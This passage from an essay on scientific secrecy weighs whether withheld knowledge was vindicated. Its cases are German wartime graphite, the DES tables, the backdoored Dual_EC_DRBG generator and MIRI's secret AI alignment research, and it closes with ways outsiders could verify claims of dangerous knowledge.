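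This may be the best story that defenders of scientific secrecy have. Its weak point is that Bothe's graphite really was unsuitable. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the wartime reports and redid the calculations. Bothe had put a neutron source inside a mass of graphite and measured the diffusion length, L, which is roughly how far neutrons travel before something absorbs them. The absorption then follows from a formula that the Americans also used:

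absorption = 1 / (3 × N² × S × L²)

Here N is the number of atoms in a given volume and S is how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Bothe found an L of about 36 centimetres, whereas good graphite gives about 50. Because the formula squares L, that difference nearly doubles the absorption. He got an absorption of 9.2 millibarns for his graphite (physicists measure such probabilities in barns) and attributed 1.7 of that to impurities and the other 7.5 to carbon itself. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's most famous physicist, had predicted 3, and the modern value for pure carbon is 3.15.

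Part of the error came from the value of S that Bothe had copied from Heisenberg, which was too low. The Americans used nearly the same one. With the modern value, his graphite comes out at 7.7 millibarns, which is still bad. Most of the remaining error came from boron, which made up about seven atoms in every million and absorbs slow neutrons some 240,000 times as readily as carbon does. A colleague had looked for boron in graphite and found none. When Bothe burned a sample to test the ash, some of the boron escaped as a gas, which nobody understood until the 1950s. So although Bothe was wrong about carbon, he was right about the graphite he could get. His sample came from Siemens, which made the purest carbon that Germany had in quantity, and it contained more boron than any graphite in Fermi's experiments.

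Heisenberg later blamed air between Bothe's bricks. Park and colleagues calculate that even 1 per cent of air would have raised the absorption to 17.7 millibarns, so there can't have been enough air to matter.

The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too. *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program* (2025), EPJ's summary of research it published, reports that tests in January 1941 discouraged Fermi in New York as much as Bothe in Heidelberg. Graphite became workable in the United States only after the Americans found petroleum coke, the raw material, from Pennsylvania with exceptionally little boron in it. Park and colleagues credit the coke with about two thirds of the improvement and purification with the rest. Germany had imported American petroleum coke until shipments stopped in January 1940.

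If Fermi had published his number, Bothe might have suspected sooner that his graphite samples were impure. But Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen found the boron within months. Germany lacked clean coke, and publication in the *Physical Review* would not have changed that. A defender of the secrecy can cite a Siemens manager who told Heisenberg in 1947 that the firm could have delivered slightly purer graphite in 1940. Park and colleagues think he may have meant graphite baked at a higher temperature, which removes metals but leaves the boron.

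Even a working reactor would have left Germany a long way from a bomb. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* reports the historian Mark Walker's argument that Germany had no Manhattan Project because its officials and scientists didn't think anyone could build nuclear weapons in time for the war. Other scholars dispute his interpretation. Withholding the number kept a bomb from Hitler only if German physicists would otherwise have read it, believed it over their own result, found clean graphite, built a reactor and turned its plutonium into a weapon before May 1945. If each of those five steps had an even chance, the chance of all five would have been about 3 per cent, and an even chance seems generous for the last two.

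The secret may also have misled allies. Weart notes that the French physicists who fled to England in 1940 had committed themselves to heavy water, and that the British followed them and considered carbon an unlikely choice. Another secret from that spring gained very little time. At the end of May, Turner withheld his paper on the element later named plutonium, and in July the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker described much the same route to a nuclear explosive in a secret report to the German army, though he expected the explosive to be neptunium.

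The study of Szilard that MIRI published in 2015 reached a similar verdict. When MIRI summarised the conclusions, it warned that nobody had separately vetted them. Szilard got many sensitive results withheld, and his efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation". This may not have made much difference, because the German programme fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. His secret patent of 1934 did not hide the chain reaction or interest the military in it. The study, which MIRI had paid for, gave only lukewarm support for secrecy in the most famous precedent, three years before MIRI adopted a secrecy policy of its own.

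Szilard's decision was probably right in expectation, though. He couldn't have known in 1940 what German coke was like, and even a 3 per cent chance of denying Hitler a bomb far outweighed the publication Fermi lost by holding back one number. The later evidence still doesn't show that holding it back helped. People who say that history vindicated Szilard tend to confuse whether his decision was right with whether it helped.

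### A silence that Soviet physicists noticed

Secrecy can also reveal that there is a secret. In June 1940 two associates of Igor Kurchatov, who later led the scientists on the Soviet bomb project, reported to the *Physical Review* that uranium atoms occasionally split on their own. No American responded to this important discovery. According to Richard Rhodes's history of the Manhattan Project, Soviet physicists also noticed that the names of prominent American scientists had disappeared from the journals, and concluded that the United States must have a large secret programme. This was premature in 1940, when Briggs's committee was doing very little, but correct by 1942.

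In April 1942 Georgy Flerov, one of the two discoverers of spontaneous fission, wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project, and cited the absence of fission papers from Western journals as evidence. It is hard to know how much the letter mattered, because Soviet spies in Britain had been sending better evidence since the previous autumn. The gap in the journals was a reason to take fission seriously, which governments needed in the early years of the war, though it couldn't teach anybody how to build a bomb.

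AI safety researchers are less likely to give themselves away like this, because the field is so large that hardly anyone would notice one missing paper.

### The tables in the Data Encryption Standard

Cryptography offers a better test than fission, because outsiders eventually rediscovered the secret and could check it against a design that was already public.

In 1973, and again in 1974, the National Bureau of Standards asked for a cipher to protect the US government's unclassified data. It consulted the NSA and chose one from IBM, which became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, in 1977. Anyone could read the algorithm, but IBM wouldn't explain all of it. At its core are eight substitution tables, called S-boxes, which each replace six bits with four and whose entries looked arbitrary. IBM said the NSA had found something sensitive in its tests and had asked the company not to discuss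 it publicly.

Critics suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use. They also suspected the agency of shortening the key so that it could try every possible key. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) was the public summary of a classified investigation. It cleared the NSA of tampering with the design, but disclosed that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had "indirectly assisted" with the tables. Outsiders had to trust the committee because they couldn't read the full study.

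The suspicion about the tables lasted until around 1990, when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis. In this technique, an attacker gets the cipher to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in chosen bits, then compares the results. If a table turns a particular input difference into a particular output difference unusually often, the attacker can use that bias to work out the key. The technique broke several other ciphers, including versions of FEAL, a Japanese cipher designed as a faster alternative to DES. DES itself held up surprisingly well. When Biham and Shamir replaced its tables with random ones, or made even small changes to them, the cipher usually became much weaker.

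Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, explained why the design rules were kept secret in a 1994 article, *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and Its Strength Against Attacks*. The IBM team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had chosen the cipher's tables to resist it. For each input difference there are 32 possible pairs of inputs, and the team required that no more than eight of them produce the same output difference, where a perfectly even spread would be two. After discussions with the NSA, the team decided that publishing its rules would reveal the attack, which other countries could then use, and that the United States would lose some of its lead in cryptography.

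The DES tables resist the attack much better than random tables would, although they had been in print since 1975 and no outsider published the attack for another fifteen years. Outsiders can test that resistance without trusting Coppersmith, IBM or the NSA. This makes the tables better evidence than an engineer's statement, twenty years later, that he knew all along, which deserves some suspicion. A different attack, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993, works somewhat better on DES, and the designers don't seem to have planned for it.

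The secret was real, and the breaking of FEAL shows that it was dangerous. Whether keeping it helped depends on whose interests count. The NSA presumably gained about sixteen years in which many foreign code-makers didn't know what to defend against, though outsiders can't tell whose messages it read as a result. FEAL's designers and anyone who relied on their cipher would have been better off if IBM had published the secret.

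The critics were right that the DES key was too short. It has 56 bits, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion, and each extra bit would have doubled the work of trying them all. At a workshop in 1976, the standards bureau's officials said that a search would take 17,000 years on their existing machines, but critics were worried about purpose-built ones. One scientist there thought that by 1990 somebody could build a $72 million machine that would try every key in a day. A partly declassified internal NSA history records that the agency tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

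Most of the scientists whom the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence consulted had said only that DES would be secure enough for at least five to ten years, and as far as is publicly known, it was. But DES remained a federal standard until 2005. Hindsight supports trusting the NSA about the tables but not about the key length.

### The generator that deserved the suspicion

A later standard for generating random numbers undercut any trust in the NSA that the DES tables had earned. Ciphers need random numbers to make their keys, and an attacker who can predict those numbers doesn't have to break the cipher. In 2006 the standards bureau, by then called NIST, approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. It used two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and the standard didn't explain how they were chosen.

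The generator keeps a secret number, s. At each step it multiplies the point Q by s to make its output, and the point P by s to make the next secret number. This multiplication is easy to do but practically impossible to undo. But if the person who chose the points set P = d × Q and kept d, that person could multiply an output by d to get the next secret number, because d × (s × Q) = s × P, and then predict everything the generator produces from then on. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, so the eavesdropper would first have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

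Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in August 2007. They were careful not to accuse anyone of doing it. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST advised against using the generator and later withdrew it. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator.

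Nobody outside the agency has produced d, so the proof is incomplete, though few cryptographers doubt the conclusion. The design also endangered people the NSA was supposed to protect. In 2015 Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, disclosed that somebody had tampered with the software in its firewalls. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced the Q in Juniper's version of the generator with one of their own. They didn't need the NSA's secret number, because they could create their Q from a secret number they chose themselves.

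In both cases the government asked people to rely on numbers that nobody would explain. The numbers in DES made the cipher stronger, but those in Dual_EC_DRBG let anyone who knew d predict the generator's output. Within about a year of NIST's approval, mathematicians showed that a back door was possible, but only a leak of classified documents showed that the NSA had probably built one.

### MIRI's abandoned programme

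MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) described in general terms the research it was withholding. The researchers wanted a new basis for optimisation, the search for good solutions to a problem, that would be easier to understand and align than gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. They also hoped to find parts of thinking whose workings people could follow, and to experiment with some difficult alignment problems. Soares wrote that none of them expected the research to fail soon, and that some hoped it might lead to a way of tackling all the basic alignment problems. He expected secrecy, on the whole, to speed up the work.

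Two years later the main effort was over. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Progress had been too slow, and he didn't know whether the cause was how they had gone about it, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) more mildly reported less concrete progress than expected. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to different experiments. MIRI deserves credit for announcing a failure that outsiders could hardly have detected.

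MIRI did publish other research in those years. In 2020 it highlighted Cartesian frames, Scott Garrabrant's mathematical framework for describing agents, and infra-Bayesianism, in which Kosoy and Alex Appel study how to reason when all of one's hypotheses may be wrong. MIRI added that its public work did not represent its research as a whole. It still doesn't seem to have released the technical details of the programme that failed.

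There is therefore no public evidence that MIRI's secret research contained a real infohazard. MIRI had code and notes, but an infohazard has to be true, and MIRI's leaders had come to doubt their approach, though Soares and others still had some hope in the theory behind it. The failure doesn't prove that the ideas were harmless, because a method that fails to make AI safe can still contain something that would make AI more powerful.

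In the 2018 post, Soares wrote that MIRI's insights were more likely to help people build powerful AI if there was plenty of time to develop them in that direction. If deep learning was already close to artificial general intelligence, the insights would probably come too late to matter. Since then AI companies have made enormous progress, mostly by training ever larger neural networks with gradient descent, the method MIRI hoped to replace. By MIRI's own reasoning, then, publication was probably less dangerous than it seemed in 2018. That doesn't make the policy foolish, since Soares had said he wouldn't be comfortable with a course of action that was safe only if time was short.

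Nobody knows whether the secrecy helped. MIRI predicted that it would speed up the research and then found the work too slow, but there was no open version to compare it with. An open version might have failed sooner, which would have had some value. Other researchers can't find out exactly what MIRI tried, so they may try it again.

One earlier concern has been tested, and it was a false alarm. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled in the 2018 post that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure its theory of logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it. The theory assigns probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved, and it involved no practical engineering. MIRI published it in 2016, and two years later Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers had no practical use for it. He also allowed that some of his colleagues' fears about other ideas might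 look "paranoid or silly" on reflection, but thought the policy would still be useful because it let people talk inside MIRI before they had decided whether those fears were justified.

### What alarm about AI can vindicate

When MIRI adopted its policy in 2018, the idea that AI might kill everyone was still eccentric in most circles. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If these fears are right, MIRI was right early and was ridiculed for it, though that may not vindicate its policy.

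Public alarm about AI would vindicate MIRI's published warning, but it is hardly evidence about the value of MIRI's unpublished research. An event supports a claim only if the event was more likely to happen with the claim true than with it false. People are alarmed by systems that large companies built from published research and their own trade secrets, and they would be about as alarmed if every idea in MIRI's files were worthless. Similarly, Hiroshima would have confirmed Szilard's warning about atomic weapons even if he had published everything he knew.

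Defenders of infohazard norms can argue that powerful AI would have arrived even sooner if safety researchers had been careless. That may be true, but the same argument could defend any secret, even a worthless one, so it needs some evidence that sharing a particular idea would have made a difference.

Hindsight could provide evidence about a decision to withhold AI research. Suppose that a researcher withholds a new training method in 2026 and posts a hash of the file that describes it. In 2029 an AI company announces the same method, along with a large improvement in its models, and the researcher releases the file. The file matches the hash, which shows that the researcher had the method in 2026, and the company's results show that it was powerful. The idea stayed out of public view for three years, though the dates don't show how much of that delay was due to the researcher's silence.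 People could still argue about whether the delay did any good, but they would have some evidence to use. There doesn't seem to be a public example of this yet.

### The secrets nobody remembers

Any list of vindicated secrets suffers from a selection effect, because people seldom remember the secrets that proved pointless. If scientists kept a thousand secrets and twenty of them mattered, historians might write about eighteen of the twenty and only ten of the 980 pointless ones. Someone who read all the histories would find 28 secrets and conclude that nearly two thirds were worth keeping, when the true figure was 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because so many pointless secrets have been forgotten.

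The public knows about Conductron's classified scrap, one of the funny cases, only because a congressional committee went through the files. Nobody has written the history of most of the other inventions for which the military requested secrecy orders.

Selection also happens within a single story. In 2014, Grace interviewed the historian Alex Wellerstein for MIRI's research on Szilard (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*). Wellerstein told her that Szilard's 1934 patent is easy to see as visionary only if one ignores the parts that were wrong or confused, and he wondered whether a visionary is just a crank who later turns out to be correct. Szilard didn't know about fission. Some of his proposed reactions would have released no energy, others relied on clusters of neutrons that aren't stable, and he wanted to begin his search with iridium, fifteen places from uranium in the periodic table.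 Wellerstein saw no good reason for anyone in 1934 to think the idea would work.

Selection can also make secrecy look less useful than it was. A secret that is never revealed or rediscovered won't appear in any history, however much good it did, while a scandal like Dual_EC_DRBG gets plenty of attention. Listing secrets before anyone knows how they will turn out would avoid both problems. A group that withholds ideas could log each one with the date, the harm it expects and a guess at how soon somebody else will find it. After ten years, someone who had no part in the decisions could review the whole log, including the ideas that came to nothing. Conjecture already requires a written list of who knows each secret, so adding predictions wouldn't be much extra work.

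## Whether outsiders can trust a claim of dangerous knowledge

Donors, students and legislators have to judge a group's claim to dangerous knowledge while that knowledge is still secret. They can't wait twenty years for someone to release the files, and in some cases nobody ever will.

### The charge of cultishness

Before MIRI had a secrecy policy, people already worried that it was a cult. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, describes the worry in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran workshops on reasoning for much the same circle.) MIRI's people had unusual beliefs, including that the world's fate rested on a few individuals, many of them in their own circle. This didn't trouble her much when she joined, since unusual beliefs can be reasonable and small groups have sometimes mattered a great deal.

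Secrecy makes the worry harder to dismiss, because outsiders can't check whether the group's confidence has anything behind it. Defenders answer with the precedent of physics and cryptography:

1. People in hazardous fields rightly keep some of their knowledge secret.
2. Advanced AI is a hazardous field.
3. So AI safety researchers may rightly keep some of their knowledge secret.
4. A practice that is right in a hazardous field is no sign of a cult.
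5. So secrecy among AI safety researchers is no sign of a cult.

The hazards of a field justify a particular group's secrecy only if that group has something worth hiding, which is what an outsider wants to find out. Hardly anyone would dispute that weapons designers should keep some things secret, and many people now accept that AI is hazardous, but a hazardous field also includes a lot of harmless work and many people who know nothing dangerous.

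The claim that secrecy is "no sign" of a cult is also too strong. A cough is a sign of tuberculosis even though most people who cough have a cold. If cults keep secrets more often than healthy research groups do, then secrecy is some evidence of a cult, no matter how many respectable physicists have also kept secrets. The precedent does show that this evidence is weak. An outsider would learn more from whether a group's members can talk to its critics and leave without losing all their friends.

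Critics also reply that state secrecy is legitimate because a legislature authorised it, courts can hear at least some complaints, and elected representatives can see the secrets, whereas MIRI's board is unelected.

An agency can have legitimate authority to keep secrets without its claims being credible. The NSA was a lawful agency with congressional oversight, but people were still wrong to trust the unexplained numbers in Dual_EC_DRBG. The only part of state secrecy that helps outsiders decide what to believe is that someone who doesn't work for the agency can sometimes read the file and report on it, as the Senate committee did with DES. A private group could arrange a similar review without state authority.

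### How far a claim should move an outsider

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much the group's word is worth. An outsider starts with some odds that the dangerous knowledge is real, and multiplies them by how much more likely the group would be to make its claim if the knowledge were real than if it weren't:

new odds = old odds × P(claim if real) / P(claim if not real)

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a group has ideas too dangerous to share. The group then says that it does. If groups are 1.5 times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 1.5 to 9, or about 14 per cent.

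The ratio is low because a group with nothing dangerous to hide also has reasons to claim secrets. A donor who reviewed AI safety charities every year listed some of these reasons soon after MIRI announced its policy. The researchers might have failed to produce anything publishable, they might enjoy believing that their secrets are exciting, or they might be doing something bad and not want to be caught. For MIRI the ratio may be even closer to 1, because it withheld most results by default, whether or not anyone thought them dangerous. An outsider can therefore infer very little from its silence about any one result.

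In an example with invented figures, 100 of 1,000 groups have dangerous knowledge, and 60 of those 100 claim to have it. Of the other 900, 360 also claim to have it, 300 because they believe they do and 60 because they are bluffing.

| What the outsider learns | Groups with real knowledge | Groups without it | Chance that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| The group claims dangerous knowledge | 60 | 360 | 14% |
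| The group claims it and is sincere | 60 | 300 | 17% |
| A reviewer who is right nine times in ten confirms the claim | 54 | 36 | 60% |
| A reviewer who is right seven times in ten confirms it | 42 | 108 | 28% |
| A friend confirms it, but would also confirm half of the false claims | 54 | 180 | 23% |

Proof of sincerity raises the outsider's confidence in the claim only from 14 to 17 per cent, because it rules out bluffing but not honest mistakes. Defenders of AI safety groups often stress that the researchers are sincere, which is probably true, but MIRI's staff were also sincere in their false alarm over logical induction.

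A good reviewer's verdict changes the probability that the knowledge is real much more, because it depends on what is in the file. If she rejects the claim, the probability falls to about 2 per cent. If she confirms it and a second reviewer, equally good and fully independent, does too, the probability rises to 93 per cent. A second reviewer who just repeats the first one's opinion adds no evidence.

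Assuming that a reviewer judges correctly nine times in ten may be generous for this field. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had technical advisers assess some of MIRI's published work, and compared it to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. A mathematician who donated to MIRI that year called the assessment quite unfair, and Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI a substantial grant, reportedly because it liked the paper on logical induction. Capable readers disagreed this much about public papers, so one reader's verdict on a secret file deserves some caution.

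A defender can also object that 10 per cent is too low a starting point. Somebody who has known the researchers for years might start at 50 per cent. The claim alone would then raise their estimate to 60 per cent, and a good reviewer's confirmation would raise it to 93. So insiders and outsiders can hear the same announcement, reason correctly and reach very different conclusions, without the outsider being hostile.

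### The 2021 dispute over secrecy at MIRI

The fullest public argument about MIRI's secrecy took place on LessWrong in the autumn of 2021. Taylor had left before the 2018 announcement, so she was describing an earlier, unannounced stage. In her account, MIRI's leaders came to believe around 2017 that human-level AI might be close, and many researchers moved to secret projects. She and others were told not to ask one another what they were working on, in case the question forced someone to reveal that they had a secret. Instead, they were to talk to an executive, who would connect people with similar projects. She said her colleagues also discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, because they thought discussing the subject openly would bring it sooner.

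Her second post, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), describes a conversation in which, as she recalls, Soares told her that the pieces needed to build artificial general intelligence were probably already out there and that someone just had to put them together. He wouldn't explain how, because that would be dangerous, but he encouraged her to work it out. She had a master's degree from Stanford, where she had studied machine learning, but thought the task was far beyond her.

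Soares replied that he hadn't meant to say the tools probably already existed, and hadn't expected either of them to come up with a workable design. Several commenters thought he was setting an exercise, in which even a design that was bound to fail would show where to do research. That would be a reasonable thing to ask of a researcher. Taylor answered that an unworkable design could not have supported what he had told her, since people have been producing such designs for decades. Whoever is right about the conversation, she had little chance of testing the claim at the time.

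Her broader argument is about donors as well as staff. MIRI asked both for a great deal on the basis of extraordinary claims, and it withheld the information they needed to evaluate those claims because the information was dangerous. It also withheld whatever they needed to judge whether *that* was true. Taylor concludes that MIRI's leaders were in effect asking people to "submit to their personal authority". She gives an example of how far deference could go. When she doubted that AI was close, someone in the community told her that she must think herself better at "meta-rationality" than Yudkowsky. (She adds that Yudkowsky would strongly reject this way of settling a question.)

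Some readers found the rules unremarkable. One pointed out that people who do classified work can't discuss it even with teammates on their own small team who have no need to know, and may not be allowed to admit that a project exists. Another explained that compartments aren't an insult, since even trustworthy people occasionally slip up. Others suggested that it makes sense to set up the rules before a dangerous secret exists, since afterwards may be too late, and that many researchers probably found blanket silence easier than working out what they could say.

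Taylor replied that the last suggestion didn't fit because the policy was compulsory. She also argued that the rule against asking protected very little, since it hid only who was on a secret project. MIRI could have let people say "I'm on a secret project" without saying more. She inferred that the rule served some other purpose, such as keeping people isolated and easier to control.

That inference seems hasty. Hiding the names of researchers who hold secrets has some value, because a thief would want to know them, and a small nonprofit with no security experience could easily write a clumsy rule without wanting to dominate anyone. But the comparison with intelligence agencies doesn't justify the rule. Such rules are normal in organisations that do background checks first and have a security officer whom employees can ask about what is secret, but the comparison can't show that MIRI had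 anything that required them. The commenter who drew the comparison took no position on whether it did.

Taylor also had a psychotic break in October 2017, and she believes the secrecy was one of many things that contributed to it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger well known in the same community, instead blamed a circle of MIRI's critics she was close to, and she rejected his explanation. One reader said an intelligence agency would at least have therapists employees could talk to about secret work. Another, who had done classified work for an American company, replied that people there could lose their clearance if they admitted to a mental health problem. Outsiders can't determine what made Taylor ill, but her argument about evidence doesn't depend on the cause.

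### What the press made of it

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI's new policy in November 2018 as the most extreme reaction yet to worries about publishing AI research. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that it was useful for somebody to take this step, if only because it would generate data about the consequences. The policy has generated little data because outsiders can't inspect the research that MIRI later gave up on.

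By September 2026 rogue AI was a national news story. A columnist at Talking Points Memo wrote that large parts of the AI world were in thrall to a "rationalist" subculture that spends its time imagining human extinction. He also noted that a controlled slowdown would benefit the leading companies financially. Yet he refused to dismiss the danger, and he shared a long warning from the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam because people he considered smart had recommended it. He repeatedly told readers that he couldn't judge whether any of it was right.

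The column doesn't discuss infohazards, and Selsam had published his argument in full. But it fairly describes how an intelligent outsider judges claims he can't evaluate himself. He looks at who is making them, what they stand to gain and who vouches for them. A group that withholds its reasoning forces everyone to judge it this way, including people who could have followed the reasoning, and a group with a strange reputation will be judged unfavorably.

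### The right to say nothing

The best defense of the norms is that nobody has a duty to publish their own ideas, which holds whether or not outsiders believe the ideas are dangerous. A novelist can burn a manuscript, and a chemist who thinks of a new poison can forget about it without asking permission. If a few researchers in Berkeley keep their notes private, they have taken nothing from anyone, and they don't need the authority of a state because they aren't silencing anybody else. Soares seems to have had something like this in mind when he wrote in MIRI's announcement that he was only explaining how he thought about the strategy, not offering an argument that should make any rational person adopt it.

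The reply works as long as the group asks for nothing in return. MIRI published that announcement on 22 November 2018. Four days later, its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) featured the post and opened the annual fundraiser. MIRI (2018) later reported raising $946,981 from 345 donors, which was well above its first target of $500,000 but below its second of $1.2 million. This wasn't underhand, since the announcement had warned donors that they would find the work harder to judge. But a group that asks for money to do secret research needs donors to believe something about that research, and a right to silence doesn't give them a reason to believe it.

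The donor who reviewed AI safety charities found it very awkward to decide whether to fund secret work. Refusing would tempt researchers to reveal dangerous ideas to win grants, while funding it on trust would reward charlatans. A researcher whose work MIRI had funded suggested judging an organisation by its public output and treating the rest as overhead. This is sensible, and it means the organisation gets no credit for its hidden research.

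A donor could also decide that a 14 per cent chance that the claim is true is good enough when the survival of humanity is at stake, and it might be for someone spending their own money. But the same reasoning would apply to every group in the table that makes the claim, and for each one that has dangerous knowledge, six have nothing.

A group also loses its right to silence when it wants others to defer to it. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* notes that MIRI was for years the default place to donate or apply for a job, and that in some areas nobody outside really knows what it tried or how it failed. Suppose a senior researcher tells a student that an approach is hopeless but the reasons are too dangerous to explain. A student who drops the approach may lose a good idea or avoid wasting two years, and can't tell which. The researcher can reasonably decline to comment,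 but advising the student to drop the approach means asking them to act on evidence that only the researcher has seen.

The need for independent checking is clearest in policy, because laws bind people who never agreed to trust the group making the claim. If a group told legislators that it secretly knew how to build a dangerous AI on a few hundred chips, and that they should therefore restrict chip sales, manufacturers and their customers would be entitled to ask for an independent review. MIRI doesn't seem to have relied on secret knowledge in this way. Its public case for stopping AI development rests on published arguments, which people can accept or reject without knowing what it keeps secret.

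### Ways to let outsiders check

The most useful remedy is a confidential outside reader. The group shows its work to someone qualified who promises not to repeat it. The reader then publishes a short verdict on whether the ideas are real and whether they are dangerous. The reader shouldn't be a friend or depend on the group for money, and must be free to publish a verdict the group dislikes. Such people are scarce in a small field, and each one adds some risk of a leak.

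AI safety groups have come close to letting outsiders check secret work and vouch for it. Conjecture's panel of trusted outsiders would have read secret work to decide whether to release it, not to tell the public whether the secrets were real. MIRI said its policy left open the option of sharing findings with selected groups, such as other closed safety teams. The donor who reviewed charities proposed that large donors read the secret work and vouch for it to small donors. He added that if MIRI was already doing this, it had not told him.

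A group can sometimes prove that it knows something without revealing what. Taylor notes that mathematicians in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries used secret methods to win public contests. In 1535 Niccolò Tartaglia beat a challenger because he had privately worked out how to solve cubic equations. Anyone could check his answers without knowing the method. For example, substituting 2 for x in x³ + 6x = 20 gives 8 + 12 = 20. A group with a secret way to train AI more cheaply could likewise train a model under supervision and let outsiders test it.

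But the demonstration would tell everyone that a cheaper method exists, and at GCHQ the question of whether something was possible turned out to be much of the secret. A demonstration also wouldn't help a group whose ideas don't yet produce working results. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI's new algorithms wouldn't be sorting pictures of cats any time soon, and that its progress showed mostly in abstract arguments.

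An easier way to support a claim of dangerous knowledge is to publish a dated cryptographic commitment, such as the hash of a withheld file. The group should add random characters to the file before hashing it, or a rival could hash likely guesses until one matched. It should also commit to its whole list of withheld ideas at once. Otherwise it could post a thousand hashes and reveal the files behind only the three that proved correct.

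Outsiders can't learn anything about a file's contents from its hash until somebody opens the file, so the hash does little to help a donor who has to decide now. It can discourage bluffing if the group also promises to open the file by a certain date. In the table, removing every bluffer raises the outsider's confidence in the claim to 17 per cent.

Fixed release dates would do more over time. A group would publish each withheld idea after, say, five years, unless an outside reader agreed that it was still dangerous. At present an idea stays secret until someone decides to release it, so it can stay secret just because people have stopped thinking about it. The same donor knew of something that MIRI had decided in 2010 not to publish. As far as he knew, it was still unreleased in 2018, and he wondered whether everyone had forgotten it.

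It is hard to tell whether any AI safety group has used hashes or release dates for withheld research, since a hash posted on a forum is easy to miss. MIRI promised neither in its announcement, and Conjecture's policy doesn't seem to require them. Conjecture published its rules partly so that others could hold it to them. Outsiders can therefore check how the company intends to treat a secret, but not whether it has one worth keeping.

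## How errors are found in work that is kept secret

Even people who are sure that their secret is dangerous still have to check whether it is correct. In open science, outsiders often do this without pay, but a secret project has to arrange for its own critics.

### What it takes to catch a mistake

A secret project needs enough competent readers to find its errors, because any single reader misses a lot. These readers should be independent of the author, or they will tend to overlook the same things. They also need a reason to object, such as rivalry with the author or a job that requires finding faults, because criticizing a colleague is unpleasant. And they need to see the reasoning and the data, since a reader who sees only a conclusion has little basis for judging it.

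Adding readers doesn't make up for a lack of independence. Suppose each reader has a 20 per cent chance of spotting a given error. Ten readers working separately will catch it 89 per cent of the time. Now suppose that half of all errors come from an assumption that everyone on the project shares, and that no insider can see these errors. Ten insiders then catch only 45 per cent of errors. An eleventh insider would add one percentage point, while an outsider who doesn't share the assumption would add eleven. The figures are invented, but they help to explain why a weapons laboratory with thousands of employees might still benefit from a rival.

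The scores below are rough, and they apply only to work that each side keeps secret.

| | US nuclear weapons laboratories | AI safety groups that withhold research |
|---|---|---|
| Enough competent readers | Good: thousands of cleared staff | Poor: a few colleagues, perhaps some chosen outsiders |
| Independence from the author | Good between laboratories, weaker within one | Poor: readers often share an employer, friends and a theory |
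| Reason to object | Good on technical points, poor when budgets or reputations are at stake | Fair: colleagues argue, but nobody gains by showing that a secret is dull |
| Access to the reasoning | Good for people with a clearance and a need to know | Good inside a project, usually none outside it |

### Rival laboratories

American scientists who accepted secrecy during the Cold War still discussed their work with each other. In *Secret Science*, Westwick (2000) describes a classified community inside the national laboratories, with its own secret conferences, publications and interlocking committees. In *The National Labs*, a review of Westwick's later book, Hoddeson (2004) points out that historians had mostly studied universities and industry instead. As a result, little is publicly known about how scientists doing secret work check one another.

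In 1952 the US government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, to compete with Los Alamos. According to the American Physical Society's *Secrecy and Physics*, the historian Peter Galison thinks the underlying reason was mistrust, caused partly by arguments over secrecy. The United States now had two groups of designers who could read each other's secret work and, as rivals, had a motive to find mistakes in it.

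Until 1992 the designers could also test their bombs by exploding them. A nuclear test was "in some sense the ultimate 'peer review'" of a design, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). (The NNSA, or National Nuclear Security Administration, runs the weapons laboratories.) Livermore's first device, fired in Nevada in 1953, was so weak that it left part of its tower standing. A year later a Los Alamos hydrogen bomb released about 15 megatons at Bikini Atoll instead of the expected 6, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. The cleared readers had missed this error. The test revealed it, but fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

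After the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, the weapons laboratories had to rely much more on peer review. The National Academies found that each of the three laboratories, including Sandia, which handles the non-nuclear parts, took part in some 800 reviews a year. About half were internal, and the rest brought in people from another laboratory or from outside the weapons complex, such as academics or British weapons scientists.

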